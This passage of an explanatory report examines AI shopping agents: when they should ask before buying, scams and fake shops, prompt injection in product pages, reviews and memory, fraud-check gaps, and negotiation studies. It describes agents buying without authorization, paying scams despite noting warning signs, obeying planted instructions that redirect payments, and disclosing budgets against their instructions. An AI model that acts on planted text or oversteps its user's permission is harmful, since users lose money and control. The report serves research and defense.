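Sixteen language models then received the cases with standing instructions at five levels of caution. The most cautious instruction was to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, and the most permissive was to just buy the best match. In some fashion cases the evidence was weak because reviews disagreed about the shopper's concern or didn't mention it. The models held back from buying in all of these cases under the most cautious instruction, but in only 60% under the most permissive one. Under the most permissive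 instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini and a few others almost never did.

Some of this comes from following the user's instructions, since a user who says "just buy the best match" has given the model more permission. The researchers nevertheless compared the models with the same human answers at all five levels. Other results are harder to excuse. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting. Models also bought the product 89% of the time when the case stated that it was a poor match for the shopper's taste, although only 29% of the human answers allowed an automatic purchase then.

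The models did respect an explicit price limit, going ahead in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above it. The price was visible from the start, which may be why they did much better than the agents that overspent at Wajo's simulated checkouts. Below the limit, price hardly affected their decisions unless the instruction was cautious, and they were about as likely to go ahead at 90% of the maximum as at 12%.

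People also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the fifteen scored about 0.25. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that many proposed permission systems apply one policy to every user, and such a policy would suit few of these fifteen. Shimizu and colleagues therefore estimated a separate line for each person, using logistic regression:

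P(automatic purchase allowed) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k))]

Each x describes one feature of the case, such as final sale or missing evidence, and each b is the weight this person gives it. Somebody who never wants an agent to buy non-returnable goods has a large negative weight on final sale. Each person gives only a few answers, so the main version starts from the pattern in other people's answers and adjusts it to fit theirs.

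Using 30 to 40 answers from a person, the method predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 79%. The researchers also tried 80 combinations of model and instruction and picked the best one for each person. The best combinations were 74% accurate on fashion and 64% on hotels, while the fitted lines were at least 80% accurate on both.

The fashion result is less impressive than it looks, because people allowed automatic purchases in only about 25% of fashion cases, and an agent that always asked would have been right about 75% of the time. For hotels the share was 50%, so the gain over always asking is substantial. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, the line between buying and asking didn't carry over between clothes and hotels. A model fitted to one kind of purchase was right less than a third of the time on the other. Answering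 30 or more questions for each kind of shopping is also a lot of work for a user.

The researchers also turned each person's weights into a short list of rules, such as asking before buying an item that can't be returned, and added it to the agent's instructions. All sixteen models then made fewer unauthorized purchases. The rate fell from 42% to 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 87% to 48% for Qwen3-Next-80B. But the agents also became too cautious, missing 36% of the purchases that people had allowed them to make without asking, up from 15%. The rules came from the same cases used in the test, so the results show whether agents follow a list, not whether the list would suit new purchases.

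The fifteen participants played a role with invented money, and most came from the researchers' own circle. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from people who would have answered differently the next day. The finding that people can like an item without wanting an agent to buy it unasked seems safe, since it only requires that many people want to be asked. The exact percentages could easily change with real shoppers.

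### When the agent should ask

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work, so it needs some way to decide. Let p be the chance that a purchase is wrong, L the amount a wrong purchase costs the user, and c the cost of interrupting. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c and, assuming they always spot a wrong purchase, loses nothing more. The agent should therefore ask when

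p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time, worth $30 an hour, so c is $0.50. Suppose also that a wrong purchase wastes the full price.

| | $6 refill | $600 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error above which to ask | 8.3% (1 in 12) | 0.083% (1 in 1,200) |
| Expected loss if the chance of error is 2% | $0.12 | $12.00 |
| What to do at 2% | Buy | Ask |

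The amount the user can't get back matters more than the price. If the airline allows cancellation for $20, a 2% chance of a wrong booking means an expected loss of $0.40, and the agent should book without asking. Repetition increases the loss. A wrong $6 refill that arrives every month for a year costs $72, which raises the expected loss to $1.44, so the agent should ask once, when the user sets up the order. If the user would miss half of the wrong purchases when asked, asking prevents only half as much loss, and both thresholds double.

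The rule applies only to purchases that the user has allowed or may have allowed. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the rule couldn't justify buying the eggs, however likely he was to enjoy them. When it's unclear whether the user allowed a purchase, p should include the chance that they didn't.

Decision theorists call the general version of this calculation the *value of information*, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Asking a question can prevent a bad purchase, and the answer may also point to a better one. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues built agents that weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

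Asking about each very small payment is never worthwhile. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied agents that pay for online services and found a median payment of $0.007. One human review costs about $1, or 143 times as much, so it would lose money even if the payment were certain to be wrong. But a thousand such payments total $7, so a single $1 review of the whole batch is worthwhile if the chance that all of them are wrong is more than about one in seven.

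The rule's biggest weakness is that the agent has to estimate p itself. Suppose it puts the chance of a wrong flight at 1 in 2,000 when the true figure is 2%. It calculates an expected loss of $0.30, which is less than the cost of a question, so it books without asking. Over 1,000 flights, 20 are wrong and users lose $12,000, when asking every time would have cost them $500. The same mistake does no harm with the $6 refill, because buying without asking is right at either probability.

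An agent that overestimates its chance of error wastes at most $0.50 of the user's time per purchase, but one that underestimates it can waste a $600 fare. The agent should therefore ask before any expensive purchase that the user can't undo, however confident it is. Overconfidence is especially likely when the agent has misread the instruction, because it then judges the purchase against the wrong goal. An agent can also misjudge the possible loss, L, as Operator did when it reported $19.68 for a $31.43 order.

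An independent check can help, as Shimizu and colleagues found when they had a second, cheaper model read the product information before each purchase and send the agent back to the user if the evidence was weak. The check caught every purchase made on weak evidence, whereas relying on the shopping model's own report would have caught 60%. Under the most permissive instruction, the agent with this check asked 181 questions, compared with 657 for an agent that always asked. However, the researchers had written the evidence to be clearly strong or clearly weak, so a real product page would be a harder test.

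Wajo's results also favour checks outside the model. Without its guardrails, Fo overspent in 3 of 9 runs, just like the other models. With them, it overspent in none, but nine runs are too few to rule out a true overspending rate as high as 28%. Across all the tests of whether Fo kept to what the user had agreed, the guardrails raised the simulated user's replies only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.82 per run.

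## Dishonest sellers and planted instructions

An agent can stay within every limit its user sets and still pay a fraudulent seller. Dishonest sellers trick the agent by forging the evidence it relies on or by planting text that it mistakes for an instruction.

Dishonest sellers use forged evidence, such as fake shops, invented reviews and made-up certificates. People fall for these too, and an agent that does is still trying to find its user a good product.

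Planted instructions, known as prompt injection, may sit in a product description, a customer review or a hidden part of the page. An agent that follows them while shopping for a lamp stops comparing lamps and may instead buy a particular one, send the payment to a different account or pass on the user's address. A person who came across the same text would probably find it odd and carry on shopping.

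### Why language models confuse content with instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A well-built shop database can hold a product named "Delete all orders" without deleting anything, because the program treats that field only as a name. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the text of every page the agent opens as one long sequence, and uses all of it to choose its next step. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. The model usually does so, but unfamiliar text can still lead it to follow a page's instructions instead.

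An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because it has to follow some of them to buy anything, such as a checkout form's instruction to enter a postcode. It has to judge whether its user would want each instruction followed, and an attacker can make a harmful one look helpful. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

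### Agents in fake shops

In *Scamlexity*, Guardio, a security company that sells scam detection, describes an early demonstration from 2025. Its researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. They opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and ordered without asking. In others it refused, or stopped and left the checkout to the person. The demonstration shows that the agent could fall for a crude fake, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen, because Guardio did not report how many runs ended each way.

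*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test and does give rates. The researchers rebuilt 363 real scam sites on their own machines, where no money could change hands. The sites included fake shops, rental listings, investment schemes and phishing pages. Each showed a warning sign before the final step, such as a rental deposit that would not count towards the rent. Six current models, mostly their developers' smaller and cheaper ones, attempted 377 tasks each.

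The agents completed the fraudulent step in 492 of 2,262 attempts, or 22%. The rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that required a payment, but only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers have presumably put a lot of effort into training models to protect passwords, whereas paying is a normal part of a buying agent's job.

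Most of these agents could recognise a scam when asked. When Wu and colleagues sent the same models back to the sites and asked whether each was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had fooled them earlier. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid the 200 roubles. Another accepted an investment that promised a return of 8,000% in 450 days.

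Agents that voiced a concern but went ahead mostly cited the user's request as their reason. They again mistook a request for permission, but here the seller benefits from the mistake.

A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it. It also cut the completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

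The warning's value depends on how common scams are. If 10 of every 1,000 shops that agents visit are fraudulent, the warning would save about 2.4 users from fraud and make about 30 honest purchases fail. At an average loss of $200 per fraud, it would save $480, so it would be worthwhile as long as each failed purchase costs the user less than $16. The 3-point increase in failed honest purchases is a rough figure because the comparison used only 53 legitimate sites.

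Real scams could fool agents more often than these sites did. Many frauds show no warning sign until the goods fail to arrive, so Wu and colleagues added one to about half of the sites. But every test began with the agent already on the scam site, and an agent that sticks to well-known shops would seldom get there.

### Microsoft's simulated market

A fake shop is an extreme case. More often, an agent has to choose between real businesses, some of which exaggerate. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, studied this in *Magentic Marketplace* by building a simulated market with agents acting for both buyers and sellers.

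In the larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each have an agent. Businesses sell Mexican food in one market and contractors' services, such as home repairs, in another. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses, receives priced offers and pays for one. It has to ask about prices and extras because the directory gives only names and descriptions.

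The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V is the value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music, V is $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with live music leaves her $12 better off, while paying $8 at one without it leaves her $8 worse off, because F is 0 and the meal is scored as worthless.

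The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. With a more realistic keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the extras.

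The agents did worse when they had more choices. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 agents ran with minimal reasoning, so GPT-5 could probably have done better. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its purchases didn't improve. No seller here had forged anything, so forged ratings can't explain the decline.

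One likely cause is that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. In a test with three businesses, agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The paper reports that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60% against 13.3%). An agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

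Taking the first offer hurts a customer when a better one arrives later, and it gives dishonest sellers an advantage. An honest restaurant may need to check whether it has a free table, but a fraudster can reply at once because the reply doesn't have to be true.

Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented awards or happy customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two other versions used prompt injection, one mild and one aggressive. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

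Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed virtually no response to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although Gemini's payments to the manipulative restaurant averaged 1.6 under the aggressive injection. GPT-4o and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all of their payments to the manipulator when they encountered planted instructions. The two open models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and fake customers. A third open model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its low payments to manipulators don't show that it resisted the tactics.

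Sonnet 4.5 resisted lies and planted instructions but still accepted the first offer, which suggests that safety training had not taught it to compare prices. A large gap in the experiment is that nobody in the market learns from experience, so cheated customers can't leave bad reviews and dishonest sellers can't refine their claims.

### What planted text can do to a purchase

Later tests examined prompt injection in shopping more closely, where its effects range from a poor choice to a stolen payment. In one test from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a planted customer review recommends a different product. The attack counts as successful only if the agent buys that exact product, so ordinary bad choices don't inflate the result. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested an agent told to be frugal. Text planted in search results and on product pages pushed it towards options two to three times as expensive.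 In one run, it paid $49.99 when the cheapest option cost $13.71.

In both cases, the user would still get a product and might suspect nothing. An attack that redirects the payment is more serious. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 33 weaknesses across three working platforms where agents trade. In one attack, a false compliance note in a service's description led agents to send payments to the attacker's account. Several widely used commercial models followed the note. Others refused, including Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, so resisting this attack doesn't require a large or recent model.

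Some agents keep notes between sessions, so an attack can continue after the agent leaves the page. In an example from *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), the page for a computer monitor contained a forged exchange between a buyer and the shop about new payment details. The agent saved those details to its memory for later orders. It also completed its current task, so its user had no reason to look for a problem. Checking each new page for planted text wouldn't stop the later thefts, because the false payment details would already be in the agent's notes.

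Buyers can use similar tricks against sellers, as customers did when they talked a shop-running agent into discounts.

### How often current models resist

The published rates at which agents resist planted instructions have improved a great deal in 2026, but they vary with the test. The security company Gray Swan developed one widely used benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark builds on a public attack competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and its 28 scenarios involve serious harms, including unintended financial transactions. Anthropic reported results from this benchmark in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with the model.

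| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic makes the models at the top of this table, which is a reason for some caution, though the benchmark was a joint project with its competitors. GPT-5.6 Luna comes last here but was the hardest to deceive of the six models in ScamWorld. The tests compare different sets of models and measure different things, but the results suggest that a model can be good at spotting scams and poor at resisting planted instructions.

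OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks that succeed against its models fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to Sol's 3.1% for a single attack on the Gray Swan benchmark. Astra's improvement is probably real, but OpenAI tested it with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it had trained Astra against, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

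Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding setting all failed in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. A shopping agent that clicks through websites is much more like the second setting than the first.

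Anthropic tested browser agents with ten attacks in each of 129 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 had resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the ranking of models can reverse between tests. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check both incoming text and outgoing actions, no attack succeeded against any of the three models. But 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios.

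The 3.70% average represents about 48 successful attacks out of 1,290, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, more than 40% of attacks succeeded.

This matters because one web page can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents running on the same model read a planted text, a 0.2% average success rate would mean 200 victims on average. But if success depends mostly on the text and the situation, the actual number is more likely to be either close to zero or in the tens of thousands. Attackers can also test texts on publicly available models and publish only one that worked. However, they face some obstacles that the tests leave out. They usually can't see a particular agent's instructions or safeguards, and repeated attempts may get them caught.

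### What fraud checks lose when an agent pays

Shops run checks against fraud, mainly to catch people who pay with stolen cards. Before accepting an order, a shop's software may look at the device, its location, the customer's past orders, and how the person moved around the site and typed. When an agent places the order from an AI company's servers, many of these signs of human behaviour are missing.

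Suppose, for example, that 1% of orders are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. One order has a new delivery address, which is five times as common in fraudulent orders as in honest ones. It also comes from an unfamiliar device (four times as common), and somebody pasted in the card details unusually fast (five times). If these clues are independent, they raise the odds to 100 to 99, or about a 50% chance of fraud. With only the address clue, the odds are 5 to 99, or about 5%, so a shop that rejects orders above 20% would accept this one.

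Riskified tested this on Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy things inside ChatGPT. According to The Paypers, the company found that 34% of the data its kind of fraud model normally uses was missing, and that orders went through that a competent system should have declined. Riskified sells fraud detection to retailers, so it gains when they worry about such gaps. The 34% figure doesn't measure how much more fraud got through, because the effect of missing data depends on which data is missing.

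The checkout that Riskified tested no longer operates. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*) and confirmed its closure the following March. Few merchants had joined, and less than 1% of shoppers who saw the buy button completed a purchase, compared with an industry average of 3–4%, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI, quoted by The Keyword, blamed the first version's lack of flexibility, and it said merchants would use their own checkouts instead. Riskified's figure therefore doesn't measure how much data shops receive from the wallet that OpenAI launched in November 2026.

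A shop's own checkout restores some of the missing information, especially if a person completes the order. If an agent operates the browser, the shop can see a device again, but the clicks look automated. Fraud systems have long treated automated clicks as suspicious, partly because people make money from bots that imitate humans, for example by viewing advertisements. Blocking these orders turns away real customers, as Ulta's security systems may have done to Muse, but accepting them means giving up a useful sign of fraud.

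Prompt injection is even harder for these systems to catch, because the hijacked agent belongs to the real customer, uses the real card and may send the goods to the usual address. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* describes a payment attack in which the transaction had valid signatures and left an ordinary-looking record.

### Could agents resist scams better than people?

Agents may well be able to resist scams better than people. An agent can read every line of the terms, and a countdown clock shouldn't rush it. The models in ScamWorld recognised 97% of scams when asked and never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that the user had supplied, a consistency few people could match.

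In a Pew survey that Guardio cites, 36% of American adults said they had bought something online that never arrived or turned out to be counterfeit, and had not been refunded. In a 2023 Michigan State University survey that AARP cites, which evidently counted different things, nearly three in four said they had bought a fake product in the previous year.

Neither survey figure is comparable with the agents' 22%, which is a rate per scam. The surveys count people who were caught at least once, without recording how many scams they avoided. Someone who meets two fake shops and has a 20% chance of falling for each has a 36% chance of being caught at least once. Someone who meets ten and has a 4.4% chance of falling for each has the same overall chance. Pew's figure is therefore consistent with people being about as easy to fool as the agents in ScamWorld, or five times harder to fool.

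The case against agents is stronger for planted instructions, which barely affect people. A shopper who uses an agent takes on a new risk, even if the agent is better than she is at spotting fake shops. Unlike people, agents that run on the same model also share the same weaknesses.

An agent explicitly told to look for fraud is probably better than a hurried person at catching scams that show a visible warning sign. Nobody has tested this directly, and Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group. The experiment would be fairly easy to run on their rebuilt sites, where people could shop without risking money.

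## Losing a negotiation

An agent can cost its user money by agreeing to a poor price, even when the counterparty is honest and the agent stays within its permissions. This happens only where prices are negotiable, as they often are for second-hand goods, cars, houses and business supplies. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

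### One bicycle at two prices

Suppose a woman selling an old folding bike would take as little as $35, and a buyer would pay as much as $70. These limits are their *reservation prices*. Any price between the two leaves both people better off than no sale, and negotiators call this range the *zone of possible agreement*. The difference between the limits, $35, is the surplus that the buyer and seller divide when they agree on a price.

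| Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $3 | $32 | 9% |
| $52.50 | $17.50 | $17.50 | 50% |
| $65 | $30 | $5 | 86% |

A price of $38 instead of $65 moves $27 from the seller to the buyer. The seller is still $3 better off than if she had kept the bike, and she will probably be content unless she learns what the buyer would have paid. If she would not accept less than $75, there would be no zone of possible agreement and the agents should give up.

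The reservation prices here are invented, but agents in an Anthropic experiment did agree on both $38 and $65 for the same broken folding bike.

Experimenters look for several kinds of bargaining error:

- *Paying over budget*: the buyer's agent agrees to $75.
- *Selling below cost*: the seller's agent accepts less than the item cost her. For a second-hand bike, the equivalent is accepting less than $35.
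- *Overpaying*: the bike is advertised at $60 and the buyer's agent pays $68, which is within his limit but more than the seller asked for.
- *Revealing the limit*: the buyer's agent mentions that he would go up to $70, and the seller's agent then has little reason to accept less.
- *Failing to close a good deal*: the agents part without a sale, and the buyer and seller together lose the whole $35.
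- *Endless haggling*: the agents go on exchanging offers after one side has stopped moving.

### Budgets, costs and haggling

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents for all of these errors. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and used 50 in the main experiment. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could, without revealing the budget unless necessary. The agents had 30 rounds to agree.

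Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, played both buyer and seller, against one another and against themselves. For each product, the buyer's agent negotiated with five budgets: 20% above retail, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 20% below wholesale. With the smallest budget, any deal breaks at least one side's limit.

| Model | Paid over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
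|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

No model overspent with either of the two largest budgets, so the rates under tight budgets were higher than these averages. Sales below cost were also most common when the buyer had little money, and Qwen2.5-7B's rate reached almost 18.5% with the smallest budget. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overspending rate, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget, which gave it fewer chances to overspend.

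When given large budgets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price. In a sample of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues often found that the seller's agent asked for the budget early on, the buyer's agent disclosed it against its instructions, and the seller's agent then quoted a price close to that figure. The researchers say many agents did this but don't give a count.

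Even when they didn't overpay, agents got smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across the five budgets. Some of that gap probably comes from the budgets themselves, because a buyer who can afford only the wholesale price must get a large discount to buy at all. But agents with plenty of money also tended to accept the seller's offer as soon as it fell within their budget.

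A user can guard against this by giving the agent a limit below the most they would pay. If the man who would pay $70 for the bike tells his agent $50, it can't give away the other $20. But he may miss out on the bike if the seller won't go below $55, a price that would have left him $15 better off. He can avoid that by having the agent check with him before it ends the negotiation.

Endless haggling was most common among weaker models with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. These agents kept asking for a discount after the seller's agent had stated its lowest price.

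Bargaining hard can also lose deals. The o3 model got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 got slightly worse prices but made the highest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the cost of having the weaker agent, using 39 negotiations that every pairing in the comparison completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1% off the retail price. The discount fell to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Having the weaker agent therefore cost the seller more than it cost the buyer.

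In dollars, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect the most expensive items, presumably homes. A seller's profit would fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and sells it for $17,200 instead of $20,000, the price is 14% lower but the profit is 70% lower.

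### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

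Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to exchange the goods. The deals in the other three markets were never carried out, so nobody lost money because of Haiku.

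Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey of ordinary users, in which people with stronger agents might also own nicer things or give better instructions.

Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four markets. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. Opus sold the folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. That $27 gap is about ten times the average effect for sellers, so the bike is not a typical case.

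In the real market, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, someone with Haiku instead of Opus would lose about $14 through worse prices. Haiku users also completed about two fewer deals, when the average person took part in five or six. They may have lost more from those missed deals than from worse prices, though nobody measured how much people valued the items.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. In the survey, participants also ranked their own results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

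Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weak evidence. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. They also ranked whole collections of purchases and sales, so someone could sensibly prefer a market where her agent found the lamp she wanted over one where it saved her $14.

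Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. One instructed his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Such instructions had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for the asking price, Anthropic estimated the effect at about $1, which was not statistically significant.

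One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent had evidently learned his taste in snowboards, but it couldn't tell from the short interview that he didn't need another.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the sums were small, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. Strangers selling cars would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, which could widen the gap between models. But people would probably give an agent more careful instructions about a car than about a bag of ping-pong balls.

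### When one side knows more

In business, one side often knows more than the other about what a deal is worth. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supplier that makes an item for $30 and a shop that sells it for $60. They negotiate an order quantity, q, and a total payment, T. The shop's agent knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the supplier's agent knows only that the two are equally likely. A shop that expects high demand has a reason to hide it, because the supplier could ask for a higher payment if it knew.

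If D is the number of units customers want, the expected profits are

Shop: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

Supplier: T − 30q

The term E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the shop can expect to sell, since it can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want. In the high-demand case, demand typically varies by about 10 units around 80. If the shop orders 80, it can expect to sell about 76 and take in $4,561. The units cost $2,400 to make, so the zone of possible agreement for the payment runs from $2,400 to $4,561, and the surplus is $2,161.

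Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set, where each model negotiated with itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators.

The study also estimated what this delay would cost if each extra round reduced a deal's value by 10% to 60%, depending on the side and the test. Under that assumption, the agents kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for the rational negotiators. Delay would usually cost real firms much less, because agents can exchange offers in seconds. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test.

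Some agents also signed contracts that lost money for their own side, despite instructions to refuse them. The three strongest models never did this, and the middle three did it in 0.6% of negotiations. The weakest three did it in 19.2%, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), neither of which reasons step by step before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason this way, had a rate of 2.9%.

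The shop's agent made most of these mistakes, probably because its calculation is harder. An agent that multiplies 80 units by $60 gets $4,800, and could accept a payment of $4,700 believing it leaves a profit, but the shop would expect to lose $139. Ordinary software can catch this error by recalculating the profit before anyone signs.

Better models may nearly eliminate loss-making contracts, but they can't stop people from losing negotiations, because when two agents divide a fixed surplus, any increase in one side's share reduces the other's.

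When both models came from the same company, the stronger one usually got the larger share. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. General ability was less useful for predicting results between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max is Alibaba's strongest model in the study, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when it sold to its rivals. A firm choosing a negotiating agent would learn more from a trial negotiation than from a general ranking of models.

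Instructions affected the split here, unlike in Project Deal. Both agents knew how much each round of delay would cost each side. When delay cost the shop little and the supplier a lot, the shop's agent got 71% of the surplus. When the costs were reversed, it got 40%. These costs explained about 14% of the variation in the split, more than any other factor in the main design. The results probably differ because Anthropic tested instructions about how hard to bargain, whereas Liang and Xu changed the numbers that determine which offers are worth accepting.

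### Warm and tough agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of instructions. People from more than 40 countries competed by writing prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. Some negotiations were about a single price, while others were about contracts with several terms.

When a deal has several terms, negotiators can enlarge the surplus as well as divide it. Suppose the bike's seller is moving house and having it collected on Friday is worth $15 to them, while $5 would make up for the inconvenience to the buyer. Agreeing to Friday then adds $10 to the surplus. Researchers call enlarging the surplus *creating value* and getting a larger share of it *claiming value*. An agent that asks about the other side's plans is more likely to find such a trade than one that only argues about the price.

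Warm agents, those that were friendly and empathetic, did better on every main measure, including deals reached, value created and value claimed. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Long conversations often ended without a deal. Deals were more common in conversations where agents expressed gratitude and asked questions.

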